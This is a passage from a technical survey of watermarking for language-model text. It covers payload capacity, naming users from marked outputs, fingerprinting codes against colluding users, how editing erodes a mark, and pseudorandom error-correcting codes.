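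A provider willing to distort the output can reduce the misses. He et al. measure distortion by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some texts to others. Each percentage point moved from overused wordings to rarer ones lowers the miss rate by at most one point. In the Canberra example, moving ten points lowers the minimum miss rate from 89% to 79%. Getting it to zero would mean using the natural wording in only 1% of answers, which no provider would want.

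Most schemes draw their shared random numbers uniformly, whatever the model is about to write. He and colleagues studied fitting the distribution of those numbers to the model's own distribution. This can't lower the minimum, but it can make the detector much simpler. With uniform numbers, the detector in the three-letter example needs the model's probabilities to find where each stretch begins and ends, and an investigator without the prompt doesn't have them. With fitted numbers, the detector can use one fixed rule for every model, such as "1 stands for a, 2 and 3 for b", and still reach the minimum.

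Keeping both the randomness and the rule fixed can make the detector miss most marked outputs. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely one-token answers from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the detector flags a token only if it equals a uniformly random token from that vocabulary. Only one random token in 100 is an answer the model could give, so the detector misses 99% of marked outputs. The best scheme with an α of 0.01 would miss none. But fitting the randomness to the model is hard in practice, because the detector must obtain random numbers whose distribution depended on the prompt. He et al. prove that such schemes exist for whole texts, and note that a real generator would need a token-by-token version and a practical way to produce the shared numbers.

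### Payload when the reader can't see the alternatives

Carrying a payload requires more than detection, because the reader has to tell many messages apart. In *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) note that watermarking text differs from the classical hiding problem because the detector has no access to the distribution that produced the text and the system has to mark one token at a time. In *ArcMark*, Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026) model watermarking as a communication channel with both constraints. The channel's state is the next-token distribution, Q, which the system gets just before it writes each token. It can't look further ahead because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. The reader has the tokens and the key, but not Q.

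Let W be the coded signal that the system wants to send at one step, which combines the message with the key. A rule x(W,Q) turns the signal and the current distribution into a token X. If the distributions at different steps are independent draws from the same source, Gilani and colleagues prove that the capacity of a distortion-free mark is

C = max I(W;X), subject to Pr(X = x | Q = q) = q(x)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing W and all rules that preserve the model's probability for each token. Gel'fand and Pinsker's formula subtracts a term for fitting codewords to a host that the hider can examine in full. This formula has no such term because the system can't plan around later states.

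The capacity can't exceed the entropy rate h. A reader who knows Q at every step can learn at least as much as one who doesn't, and even that reader learns at most the entropy of each token given Q, which averages h. If the reader doesn't know Q, the capacity may be much lower.

Gilani and colleagues calculate the capacity exactly for one idealised class. At each step the model has two possible tokens, each with probability one half, and every pair from the vocabulary is equally likely. Each token therefore has 1 bit of entropy, but for a large vocabulary the capacity is only about 0.2787 bits per token.

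Numbering the vocabulary shows how the rest is lost. The system first XORs the message bit with a random bit from the key, so that both tokens in the pair stay equally likely to be chosen. It then writes the lower-numbered token to send a 0 and the higher-numbered one to send a 1. If a reader sees a token nine-tenths of the way up the numbering, the other token was probably lower, so the bit sent was a 1 with probability 0.9. That is worth 0.53 bits of information, while a token in the middle of the numbering is worth none. The average over all positions is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.2787 bits, which is the most any rule can achieve.

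At that rate, carrying 32 bits takes at least about 115 tokens. A reader who knew both candidates at every step would need only 32, so not knowing the alternatives makes the required text more than three times as long.

The 0.2787 figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit for English, because real text departs from this class in several ways, some of which raise the capacity and others lower it. Many tokens are almost certain, while others have dozens of plausible alternatives. The candidates are also rarely random pairs, so a reader who sees "cold and grey" can guess that "overcast" was a candidate and "sugary" wasn't. A smaller vocabulary raises the capacity, to two-thirds of a bit with three tokens and a full bit with two. Distributions in a real text also depend on each other, but the theorem assumes they are independent.

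Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, gives a rough estimate of h for real text. Gilani and colleagues report a perplexity of about 3.9 for 300-token unmarked texts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. That is roughly 2 bits of entropy per token, so about 16 tokens could carry 32 bits if a reader could use all of the entropy. They sampled at a temperature of 1, however, and lower temperatures reduce entropy. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models also tend to have lower entropy, because they concentrate probability on fewer next words.

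ArcMark is also the name of a working scheme, which arranges the vocabulary around a circle in a keyed order and turns the message into a series of points on the circle. At each step it writes a token as close to the current point as the model's probabilities allow. The decoder compares the whole text with the series for every possible message and picks the best match. For a 32-bit message, that means checking about 4.3 billion candidates.

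Gilani and colleagues tested payloads of 8 to 32 bits in texts of up to 300 tokens. ArcMark recovered the complete message more often than BiMark, an earlier distortion-free scheme, and its lead grew with the payload. BiMark decides each bit by a vote among tokens, so one poorly supported bit can make the whole message wrong. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) addresses this weakness with a scheme in which each token carries evidence about every payload bit. During generation, the encoder prioritizes the bits with the weakest support so far. The scheme was more accurate than eight others on messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits, and its lead was wider for longer messages.

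### Models that see several words at once

Some newer models don't write strictly from left to right. A diffusion language model begins with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, so it has probabilities for many positions at the same time. Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, ask how much a mark gains if the system can inspect a whole block of distributions before it chooses any tokens. The capacity they find is

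C = max [I(U;X) − I(U;S)]

where S is the next-token distribution, X the token and U the hidden codeword. This is Gel'fand and Pinsker's formula for memory with defective cells, with the extra condition that the tokens keep the model's distribution.

In the idealised class with two equally likely tokens, text behaves almost exactly like memory with stuck cells. The system splits the vocabulary into halves A and B, where a token from A means 0 and one from B means 1. In a large vocabulary, about half of all pairs have one token in each half, so the system can write either bit. In the other pairs, both tokens come from the same half, so the position is stuck at one value. The system can code around these stuck positions, which gives a rate of 0.5 bits per token.

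Guo and colleagues give 0.5 as a rate that a two-valued codeword can achieve, but their general formula allows more. If the codeword is the token itself (U = X), the difference in that formula becomes the entropy of X given S, which is 1 bit in this class. Seeing far enough ahead can therefore eliminate the entire loss caused by the reader's ignorance, at least for very long blocks.

| What the system and reader know (two even candidates per token) | Bits per token | Tokens for 32 bits, at least |
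|---|---|---|
| System sees one step at a time, reader doesn't see the candidates | 0.2787 | 115 |
| System sees the whole block, two-valued codeword | 0.5 | 64 |
| System sees the whole block, any codeword | 1 | 32 |

These rates keep the mark hidden only in the limit of long blocks. Guo and colleagues allow a small statistical difference from the unmarked model that shrinks as the block grows, while ArcMark requires exact equality on average over keys. Guo and colleagues also assume that the reader knows the joint distribution of codewords, tokens and model probabilities for each block. That is less than full access to the model and prompt, but more than an investigator with a text of unknown origin would usually have.

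The experiment was small. It used the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with two blocks of eight tokens, kept the 20 most likely versions of each block, and set the temperature to 2 or higher to create more choice. With an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token, the scheme carried 0.375 bits per token with fewer than 10% of bits wrong. That rate is close to the entropy, but at a 10% error rate a 32-bit user number would rarely come through intact. Longer blocks would improve the code, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with length.

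### Facts, corrections and code

All of these methods run into trouble when the next word is nearly fixed. *QuantileMark* (2026) gives a limit for individual tokens in a scheme that divides the line from 0 to 1 into M equal bins and lets the message choose the bin. A token of probability p covers a stretch of length p, so a likely token covers many bins and can't single one out. Seeing it reveals at most

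min(log₂ M, −log₂ p) bits

A token reveals at most 1 bit if its probability is 0.5, 0.15 bits if it is 0.9, and 0.014 bits if it is 0.99. Using more bins doesn't raise these limits.

In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so Claude's mark can't influence the next word. *SSG* (2026) lists code, mathematical reasoning and structured formats such as JSON as typical low-entropy tasks. Changing one symbol may break a program, though the wording of its comments can still vary. A long program can make up for some of this in a way that a short function can't, since 320 tokens at an average of 0.1 bits each have 32 bits of entropy in total.

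A watermark is even harder to detect in proofread text, because someone else wrote most of the words. Suppose Claude corrects a 1,000-token essay and has an even choice between two tokens in only ten places. Under Gumbel sampling, those ten tokens raise the expected score from 1,000 to 1,005, while chance alone typically moves it by about 32. Given the ten places, a detector could ignore the other 990 tokens, but it has only the finished essay.

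Low entropy also isn't a reliable guide to which words matter. A model may assign substantial probability to both "May 12" and "May 21" even when the right date is in its prompt, and a mark uses that uncertainty to carry its signal as if either date would do. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, gave models documents containing the answers and compared their factual accuracy with and without marks. Accuracy fell under all six methods they tried, including green lists, Gumbel sampling and a version of SynthID. With green lists, it fell most for numbers and dates.

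The result for Gumbel sampling and SynthID is puzzling because a mark that preserves the distribution of whole answers should, averaged over keys, turn wrong answers right as often as it turns right answers wrong. Ye and colleagues attribute the added errors to earlier marked words, which they found drew the model's attention away from the supplied facts. But unmarked sampling produces the same wordings equally often, so something outside that guarantee probably contributes, such as testing with a few fixed keys or repeated contexts. Their remedy strengthens the model's attention to the source and leaves factual words unmarked, so only the remaining words can carry the mark. At the same detection rate, it removed about 90% of the added errors.

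Theorists have meanwhile reduced the entropy that a mark needs. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies marks that no efficient test can detect without the key, even across many outputs. Earlier schemes of this kind that could survive scattered edits needed many tokens with entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 13 bits for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Ordinary prose has far less entropy per token. The new scheme needs only about 1 bit per token in a constant fraction of the tokens, however large the vocabulary, provided the passage is long enough.

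Their scheme embeds a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. When the model has little choice of next token, it sometimes writes one that doesn't match the codeword, which the code treats as one more error. The mark survives if just under half the tokens are replaced at random. No scheme can withstand many more deliberate replacements at 1 bit per token. If a text consists of coin flips, changing up to half of them can produce about half of all possible strings, and a detector that still found the mark in all of those would flag random strings about half the time.

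The guarantee rests on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise, which holds that solving large systems of yes-or-no equations, some with wrong answers, takes nearly exponential time. To survive random deletions too, the scheme needs either a stronger code that nobody has yet built or a further assumption that the mismatches between text and codeword look like random noise. Mazor and colleagues consider that further assumption unrealistic for most natural language if taken literally, since neighbouring words are correlated and their entropy varies. Some outputs also have too little entropy for the scheme, which needs a constant fraction of tokens to have 1 bit each. The sentence about Canberra has too little, and a page of configuration code may too.

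## How much text it takes to name a user

Naming the user who generated a text takes more information than detecting a mark, because it means choosing among N users instead of between two explanations. Each time N doubles, the text has to supply one more bit. Li and colleagues calculate how many tokens this takes in the best case, where the reader knows the model's probabilities at each step and has every user's key. Real investigators usually know less, so they need more text.

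### Adding up what each token reveals

Let S be the secret that a mark carries, which may be a user number, a message or both. Li and colleagues define the information profile of a marking scheme as

ν(t) = I(S; Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁)

This is how much a reader who has the register learns about S from token t, beyond what the earlier tokens revealed. The profile sums over the whole text to I(S;X), the total information the text reveals about S.

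Suppose a service has two users, Ann and Ben, and its model writes only pairs of fair coin flips. Ann's key makes the two flips match, and Ben's makes them differ. The first flip reveals nothing about the user, so ν(1) is 0. Comparing the second flip with the first identifies the user, so ν(2) is 1 bit. Each flip looks fair on its own, so a reader who examined them separately would not detect the mark.

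The total limits attribution through a result called Fano's inequality. If a text reveals I bits about which of N equally likely users produced it, any method of naming the user is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N

If a text reveals only 15 bits of information about a 32-bit user number, any attempt to identify the user from it will give the wrong name at least half the time. The same limit applies to extraction.

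### Two prices for a name

With a distortion-free mark, n tokens can reveal at most n·h bits, where h is the entropy rate. Naming one of N users therefore takes at least about log₂ N / h tokens.

Other schemes, such as green lists, change the model's probabilities. If each user's key can shift each token's distribution by a KL divergence of at most Δ, no entry in the profile can exceed Δ, and naming one of N users takes at least on the order of log₂ N / Δ tokens. Shifting an even choice to 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.029 bits, so naming one of 2³² users, which requires 32 bits, takes at least about 1,100 such tokens. After 500 of them, the text carries at most 14.5 bits about the user, and any method still picks the wrong user more than half the time. For a reader testing one known key, however, 14.5 bits would be good evidence of a mark, with odds of roughly 20,000 to 1.

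A mark with no distortion can identify users in less text than one with a little, because Δ limits the change under each key separately. A distortion-free mark such as Gumbel sampling has no such limit, so a single key can determine every word.

Li and colleagues compared detecting a watermark with naming the user, using a green list on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step, and green tokens got a bias of 2. Green tokens made up 62% of the text under the right user's key and 25% under anyone else's. Detection levelled off near its maximum by about 28 tokens, however many users there were. Naming the correct user half the time took 16 tokens with 2⁸ users and 61 with 2²⁸.

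That is about 2.3 tokens for each doubling of the number of users, which matches the theory. The divergence between a 62:38 split and a 25:75 split is 0.44 bits, so each extra bit of user number should take about 2.3 tokens. Extending the line to 2³² users gives roughly 70 tokens. With only 256 users, naming reaches 50% accuracy before detection levels off, but 50% is a much lower standard, and far too low for accusing anybody.

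A simulation with a fainter mark shows more clearly that identifying the user is harder than detecting the mark. The scheme tilted some coin flips to 58:42 and left the others fair. With 4,096 users and 1,400 flips, it detected the mark 99% of the time and identified the correct user 28% of the time.

### A threshold that protects innocent users

Li and colleagues prove that a distortion-free scheme can reach the log₂ N / h rate. Each user's key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each number determines one token, so each key produces exactly one text for a given prompt.

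The decoder begins by working out the text's surprisal, −log₂ p(X), where p(X) is the probability that the model would write that text. It gives no name unless the surprisal exceeds

log₂(N/δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of naming an innocent user. If the text passes, the decoder looks for a key that would have produced it word for word, and names that key's owner. If several keys fit, it may name any of their owners.

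Suppose Carol is innocent and another user produced the text. Carol's key leads to one particular text, and the decoder can name her only if the other user's output is identical. This has probability p(X), which the threshold keeps below δ/N. The decoder therefore names Carol with probability at most δ/N, and names any innocent user with probability at most δ. This holds for every text length and every model, whatever keys the innocent users have. The reasoning also covers text that a person wrote without access to the keys, but the guarantee is then an average over the random choice of keys.

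The chance δ applies to each text that a provider checks, so a provider that checks a million texts with δ at 1% could accuse up to 10,000 innocent people. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises the threshold by 10 bits, which takes only 5 more tokens of prose at 2 bits per token.

Using the same identification marks just to detect machine-made text is riskier, because a detector that flags a text whenever any user's key seems to match can produce a false match for each user. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, found that for a fixed rate of misses, the false positive rate rises uncontrollably when there are many users or the text is short. They recommend against deriving the detection score from the identification score.

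### A coin that lands heads one time in ten

As an example, Li and colleagues replace the language model with a biased coin that lands heads one time in ten. Each flip has 0.47 bits of entropy, so naming one of 2³² users takes about 68 flips, plus about 9 more if δ is 5%.

A more obvious method accepts any matching key and waits until the text is long enough to rule out chance matches. Two independent flips of this coin agree with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so after n flips about 2³² × 0.82ⁿ wrong keys still match on average. It takes 112 flips for that number to fall below one.

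The average number of matching keys is misleading because a few very predictable texts dominate it. At 68 flips the average is about 5,900, and more than 40% of that comes from the one text with no heads. That text turns up less than once in a thousand times, but when it does, it matches over 3 million innocent keys. The threshold decoder names no one in such cases. In simulations, a decoder without the threshold named innocent users at 10 to 10,000 times the target rate.

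But the formula is a limit for very large N, and it isn't exact at N = 2³². At 77 flips, a text passes the threshold only if it has at least 8 heads, which happens 51% of the time. Raising that to 98% takes 114 flips.

The naive count overstates the required length for the coin by a factor of 1.64. Li and colleagues measured the same factor on text from three small language models and got 1.61 for GPT-2, 1.60 for Pythia-410M and 1.57 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The factor barely changed even though the entropy rate fell from 5.5 to 3.4 bits per token. Larger models tuned for chat might behave differently.

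The log₂ N / h result assumes unedited text. If someone changes a single word, the true user's key no longer produces that text, and the decoder finds no match. Li and colleagues leave open whether a decoder that tolerates edits could keep the same rate or would need something like the extra 60%. The decoder also has to search the whole register, so its running time grows with the number of users.

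Average entropy can also be a poor guide to how much text it takes to identify a user. Li and colleagues consider a source that has a 50% chance of writing a string of all zeros and otherwise writes a string of fair coin flips. Its entropy averages half a bit per symbol, but a string of all zeros never identifies its user, however long it gets. A model that gives many users the same stock refusal has a similar problem.

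### The 32-bit number in prose and code

The table applies the log₂ N / h formula to several entropy rates. The last column limits the chance of naming an innocent user to one in a million, which adds about 20 bits.

| Text | Entropy, bits per token | Tokens for 32 bits | Tokens with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose from GPT-2 | 5.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Prose from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.4 | 10 | 16 |
| Prose from Qwen3-8B | 2 | 16 | 26 |
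| Code with some freedom (assumed rate) | 0.5 | 64 | 104 |
| Code with little freedom (assumed rate) | 0.1 | 320 | 520 |

The Qwen3-8B rate comes from the perplexity that Gilani and colleagues reported. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports four to five characters per token, so 26 tokens is a little over 100 characters, or about one sentence. It also found that as a model is given more of a text, it can predict a growing share of the next tokens with near certainty. Later tokens in a long document may therefore carry less information than average.

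The rates for code are illustrations, since no single rate fits all code. *EARL* (2025) examined more than 210,000 generated tokens of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and found that the low-entropy positions were almost all fixed grammar, such as module headers and white space. Entropy also depends on how familiar the language is. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same seven operations for graphics chips in several languages, and both were less certain in the obscure TVM IR than in the widely used CUDA. The same function might therefore have room for a user number in one language but not in another.

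Working systems need much more text than the table suggests. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) reports recovering payloads of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens. At 2 bits per token, an ideal scheme could carry 24 bits in 12 tokens. The difference is partly because a practical reader doesn't know which other words the model could have written. Results were also weaker for very short texts from some models tuned to follow instructions, whose word choices have less entropy. A paragraph or two of ordinary prose is therefore a more realistic minimum than a sentence for naming a user, even when nobody has edited the text.

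### One budget for the name and the message

A user number and a message share the same total information, I(S;X). If a text can carry 40 bits and the user number takes 32, only 8 remain for anything else, such as the model version. Li and colleagues show that one code can divide the total in any proportion, at least for sources whose words depend only weakly on much earlier words. A provider that also wants to record the date and the conversation needs longer texts or must accept less certainty about the user.

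Localisation depends on where in the text the information lies. Li and colleagues use "footprint" to mean the set of positions a mark affects. A deliberately crude scheme that writes the user number openly in the first few tokens has the smallest useful footprint. With a vocabulary of 50,000, three tokens can hold 32 bits, whatever the model's entropy. But the opening would be gibberish, and deleting it would remove the mark.

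A mark that has to survive cropping must reach every part of the text. If a reader should be able to detect it in any w consecutive tokens out of n, the m marked positions have to satisfy

m·w ≥ n − w + 1

Twenty marked positions in a 1,000-token text can protect only excerpts of 48 tokens or more. To protect very short excerpts, the mark has to affect a large share of the tokens.

To also tell which part of an n-token text an excerpt came from, a reader needs an excerpt of w tokens, where w·Δ is at least about log₂(n/w). For a 1,000-token text with Δ at 0.029 bits, that is roughly 110 tokens. Both limits assume that marking one position doesn't change the rest of the host, and the limit for locating an excerpt also assumes that separate blocks are independent. A mark added to a finished image comes closer to meeting these assumptions than one in generated text, where changing a word affects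 everything after it.

An investigator may want to label every token when several differently marked systems contributed to one document. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) derives the best rule for this under Gumbel sampling. A single token is weak evidence, so the rule also uses evidence from the neighbouring tokens.

### When users pool their outputs

So far each text has had a single user, but several users can also compare and combine differently marked copies to hide who was involved. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) illustrate this with a film distributor that sends each reviewer a slightly different copy, with one symbol of the reviewer's codeword hidden in each scene. Reviewers who want to leak the film can mix scenes from different copies.

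Analysts usually rely on the marking assumption, which *The Blob* (2020) states as a rule about positions. Where all the colluders' copies have the same symbol, the colluders must leave it unchanged, because they can't tell that it is a mark. Where the copies differ, they may use any of the symbols their copies have at that position.

Plain user numbers fail under this rule. If users 01 and 10 combine their copies, they can produce 00 or 11, which belong to two innocent people. In the 1990s, Boneh and Shaw studied codes that avoid this, called fingerprinting codes. With high probability, these codes let the distributor identify at least one member of any group of up to c colluders without accusing an innocent user. The distributor can't count on catching more than one, since the group may leak one member's copy unchanged.

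Some chance of error is unavoidable. Suppose a codeword is built from the symbol that most of three users have at each position. Any two of the three could have produced it, because at each position at least one of them has the majority symbol. No user belongs to all three pairs, so any fixed rule that accuses someone will sometimes accuse an innocent person. Huang and Moulin (2010) cite the general result that no deterministic binary code has zero error in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*.

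Tardos therefore made the code random. For each position, the distributor secretly picks a probability and gives every user a 1 with that probability. When a leaked copy appears, the distributor scores each user by how well their codeword agrees with it, giving more weight to agreement on rare symbols. Tardos proved that a length of

100·c²·ln(N/ε)

is enough for N users, c colluders and an error probability of ε. The square arises because each colluder contributes only about 1/c of the leaked symbols. That shifts the expected score per position by an amount proportional to 1/c, and detecting a shift k times smaller takes about k² times as many positions.

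Later work mostly reduced the constant. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, found that typical error rates need a code only about a fifth as long. *The Blob* gives (π²/2)·c²·ln(N/ε) as sufficient for binary codes. No binary code can do much better than 2c²·ln N when c and N are large, according to *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (2014). For 2³² users and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, the formulas give these lengths in bits:

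| Colluders | Tardos's original code | Later sufficient length | Limit for large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,400 | 710 | 180 |
| 5 | 90,000 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 360,000 | 17,800 | 4,400 |

Protecting against even two colluders thus takes more than twenty times as many bits as a plain user number. Janas and colleagues embedded 24 bits in 200 tokens. At that rate, 710 bits would take about 5,900 tokens, and 17,800 bits would take about 148,000, the length of a substantial novel. If the colluders can also erase a fifth of the positions where their copies agree, the code must be about 1.6 times as long.

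Scoring users one at a time wastes some of the evidence. Huang and Moulin note that decoders that work this way can't reach the full capacity, and that those that can are too complex to use unless computing power is unlimited. With 2³² users, even scoring every pair would mean scoring about 9 billion billion pairs.

Codes of this length are easier to fit into a model than into its text. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives each company that licenses a model a copy with its own Tardos-style codeword, hidden in how the model routes inputs among its internal components. The method can identify who leaked the model even if licensees average their copies together, up to a group size that depends on the code and the number of licensees. It does not identify who generated a particular text.

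### Tracing colluders through generated text

Cohen and colleagues apply fingerprinting codes to text. They start from a zero-bit mark that nobody can detect without the key, and treat an output as a series of blocks, each with enough entropy to carry that mark on its own. For an L-bit codeword, the provider creates 2L keys, one for a 0 and one for a 1 at each position. Before writing each block, the system picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. The detector tries all 2L keys on the text and fills in the bits whose marks it finds.

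Colluders who combine blocks from their own outputs can't create a convincing mark for a bit that none of them has, so the marking assumption follows from the zero-bit scheme's low false-positive rate. They also can't tell which position a block stands for, so they can't deliberately keep only the blocks for one position and leave the reader with a single bit. For marks that users can detect without the key, Cohen and colleagues can prove tracing only when nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders appears in the final text.

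When each block carries the bit at a random position, many blocks repeat a bit that the reader already has. Recovering all L bits takes about L·(ln L + λ) blocks, where the chance of failure is e^−λ. Half the positions are filled after about 0.7·L blocks, but the last few take a long time, so for large codes it is more efficient to use a longer fingerprinting code that tolerates missing symbols.

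The proven guarantees require a lot of text. With λ set to a modest 20 and prose at 2 bits per token, the zero-bit scheme that Cohen and colleagues analyse in detail needs blocks of about 13,000 tokens for its guarantee to hold. A 32-bit user number would take about 750 blocks, or roughly 10 million tokens, without any protection against collusion. A practical system could probably work with far less text, but without the proven guarantee.

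With this design, detecting that a machine wrote a text still takes only one block, though identifying the user takes more text. Detection is also fast, because the number of keys grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Tracing colluders is slower, because existing fingerprinting codes compare the recovered codeword with every user's, but an investigator with a list of suspects can check only theirs.

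The blocks may also come from many outputs. Earlier guarantees covered one reply to one prompt, but people normally exchange many messages with a model and keep the parts they like. Cohen and colleagues prove that their scheme works when a user chooses each prompt after seeing the previous replies and assembles a text from all of them. One of their examples is a bot that runs romance scams through a chat model. Each message may be too short to identify the account behind it, but a victim who saved months of messages could give investigators much more text to analyze.

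## How payload shrinks when part of the output is edited

A scammer who rewords some of the model's messages before sending them damages the watermark, intentionally or not. How much of the user number can still be recovered depends on how many of the watermark's coded bits the edits change, and on whether someone decoding it can still tell which coded bit is which.

### Flipped bits and replaced words

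The earlier example of 10% word swaps used the simplest model of editing, in which each coded bit flips independently with probability p. Information theorists call this the binary symmetric channel, and its capacity per coded bit is

1 − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p.

Dividing 32 by the capacity gives the fewest coded bits that can carry a 32-bit user number:

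| Bits flipped | Capacity per coded bit | Coded bits for 32 bits, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | 61 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 116 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 270 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 1,100 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | about 4,400 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | about 111,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

When the error rate p is near one half, the capacity is roughly 2.9 × (½ − p)², so halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the required length. Randomizing the bits does the most damage, because it brings the error rate to exactly one half. A received 1 is then equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, and more text doesn't help. Flipping more than half the bits does less damage, because a reader who knows that 90% of them were flipped can invert every bit and face an error rate of only 10%. If all the bits were flipped, inverting them again would recover everything.

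A faint mark behaves like a strong mark with some of its bits already flipped. *SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that tilting an even choice to 60:40 carries 0.029 bits per choice, the same as fixing the choice outright and then flipping 40% of the bits. Flip rates p₁ and p₂ from two sources combine into a total rate p by the rule 1 − 2p = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂). If an editor flips 10% of the bits in a text with a 60:40 mark, the total flip rate rises from 40% to 42%, and the user number takes about 1,700 coded bits instead of 1,100.

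Editors replace words, though, and a replaced word doesn't always flip a bit. If the key gives every token in the vocabulary a random bit, a substitute picked without the key has the right bit half the time. Replacing 20% of the tokens then flips only about 10% of the bits. Many text marks lose more than this, because they compute those random bits afresh at each position from the preceding few tokens. One replacement then also garbles the reading of the tokens after it. With a window of w preceding tokens, a bit is readable only if its own token and the w tokens before it are intact. When an editor replaces a share s of the tokens, the flip rate is

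(1 − (1 − s)^(w+1)) / 2

The next table gives the fewest coded bits needed to carry a 32-bit user number if the flips are independent and the mark had no errors before editing.

| Tokens replaced | Bits don't depend on earlier tokens | Bits depend on the previous three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 |
| 30% | about 82 | about 760 |
| 50% | 170 | about 11,300 |

### When words go missing

Unlike substitutions, deletions and insertions shift every later bit. If someone deletes the first bit of a 1,000-bit codeword, all the others move up one place. About half the bits then differ from the original when compared position by position, as with an unrelated string, even though there was only one edit. Edit distance is a fairer measure, defined as the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one string into another.

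If the reader knew where the gaps were, a deletion rate of d would leave a capacity of 1 − d, because every surviving bit would still be readable. If the reader doesn't know, the capacity is lower and much harder to calculate. Under random flips, each received bit depends on a single sent bit, so one position is enough to work out the capacity. After deletions, the tenth received bit might have been the tenth, eleventh or twelfth sent, so the calculation has to include every possible alignment of the whole string. There are about 17 trillion ways to delete 10 of 100 bits. The loss also depends on the codeword. Deleting any of the three zeros in 0001 gives 001, so the reader can't tell which zero is missing but loses no information by not knowing.

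A common remedy is to put markers at regular intervals so that the decoder can find its place again. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that a hidden mark can't use such markers, because regular structure would reveal it. Similarly, a short window of preceding tokens survives edits better than a long one, but the same contexts soon recur and outputs begin to show correlations.

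### Codes with no visible structure

Christ and Gunn address this problem with a pseudorandom code, which Mazor and colleagues also use in their watermark for low-entropy text. The method treats the model's output as a string of bits. For each response, the system draws a new codeword and uses it in place of the random numbers normally used to sample the output.

Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword bit is 0, the system writes 0. If the codeword bit is 1, it writes 1 with probability 60%. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the system still writes a 1 in 30% of cases. The written bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. The match rate rises to 100% when the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and falls to 50%, no better than chance, when the model is certain of the next bit. The detector can therefore treat the text as a noisy copy of the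 codeword, without needing the prompt or the model. In this example, the model's preferences flip 20% of the codeword bits. If an editor then flips 10% of the written bits, 26% of the final bits differ from the codeword.

The codewords must differ from one answer to the next, or every answer would lean towards the same words in the same places. What they share is a secret list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions, such as 3, 17 and 42, and requires them to hold an even number of 1s. To make a codeword, the system picks a random string that passes every check, flips a fixed share of its bits at random, and combines it with a fixed random string called a pad. The detector removes the pad and counts how many checks the text passes. Unrelated text passes about half. If a share p of the bits is wrong, a check on t positions passes with probability

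½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t

When each check covers three positions and 10% of bits are wrong, 76% of checks pass, and about 60 checks are enough to put that pass rate four standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. With 40% of bits wrong, only 50.4% pass, and reaching the same confidence requires about 250,000 checks.

Checks that cover few positions are easier to read through noise but also easier for an outsider to find. There are about 166 million ways to choose three positions out of 1,000, and a computer could test them all against a collection of marked answers. Choosing ten positions gives about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length. The number of combinations then grows faster than any fixed power of the length, while the evidence in each check shrinks only as a fixed power. A long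 enough codeword can therefore stay hidden from outsiders and still survive any fixed flip rate below one half. The guarantee also covers flips chosen by an attacker without the key, because the pad makes those choices unrelated to the checks.

The deliberate flips stop anyone with enough codewords from working out the secret checks by ordinary algebra. An attacker must instead solve learning parity with noise, the same noisy-equations problem that protects Mazor and colleagues' mark. Christ and Gunn's proof needs one of two assumptions about codewords of length n. The first is that even attackers whose running time grows like 2 to the power √n can't solve this problem. The second is that polynomial-time attackers can't solve it and also can't tell a random linear code from one with a hidden check on a few positions, a problem called planted XOR. The planted XOR assumption is less established.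 An anonymous reviewer pointed out that an existing result disproved the version in an earlier draft, and Christ and Gunn had to change its parameters.

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) favours the public-key version for its broader uses. In this version, anyone can embed a mark, but only a regulator with the secret key can detect it.

The code described so far carries no payload. The simplest way to add one is to write a codeword for every 1 in the message and a random string for every 0. A 32-bit user number then takes 32 blocks, each long enough to detect on its own. For long messages, Christ and Gunn send only a short random seed this way. They expand the seed into a long pad and use it to disguise the message, which is encoded with an ordinary error-correcting code. The payload rate then approaches that of the ordinary code. This doesn't help with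 a 32-bit user number, because the seed has to be longer than 32 bits to stop an attacker from trying every value.

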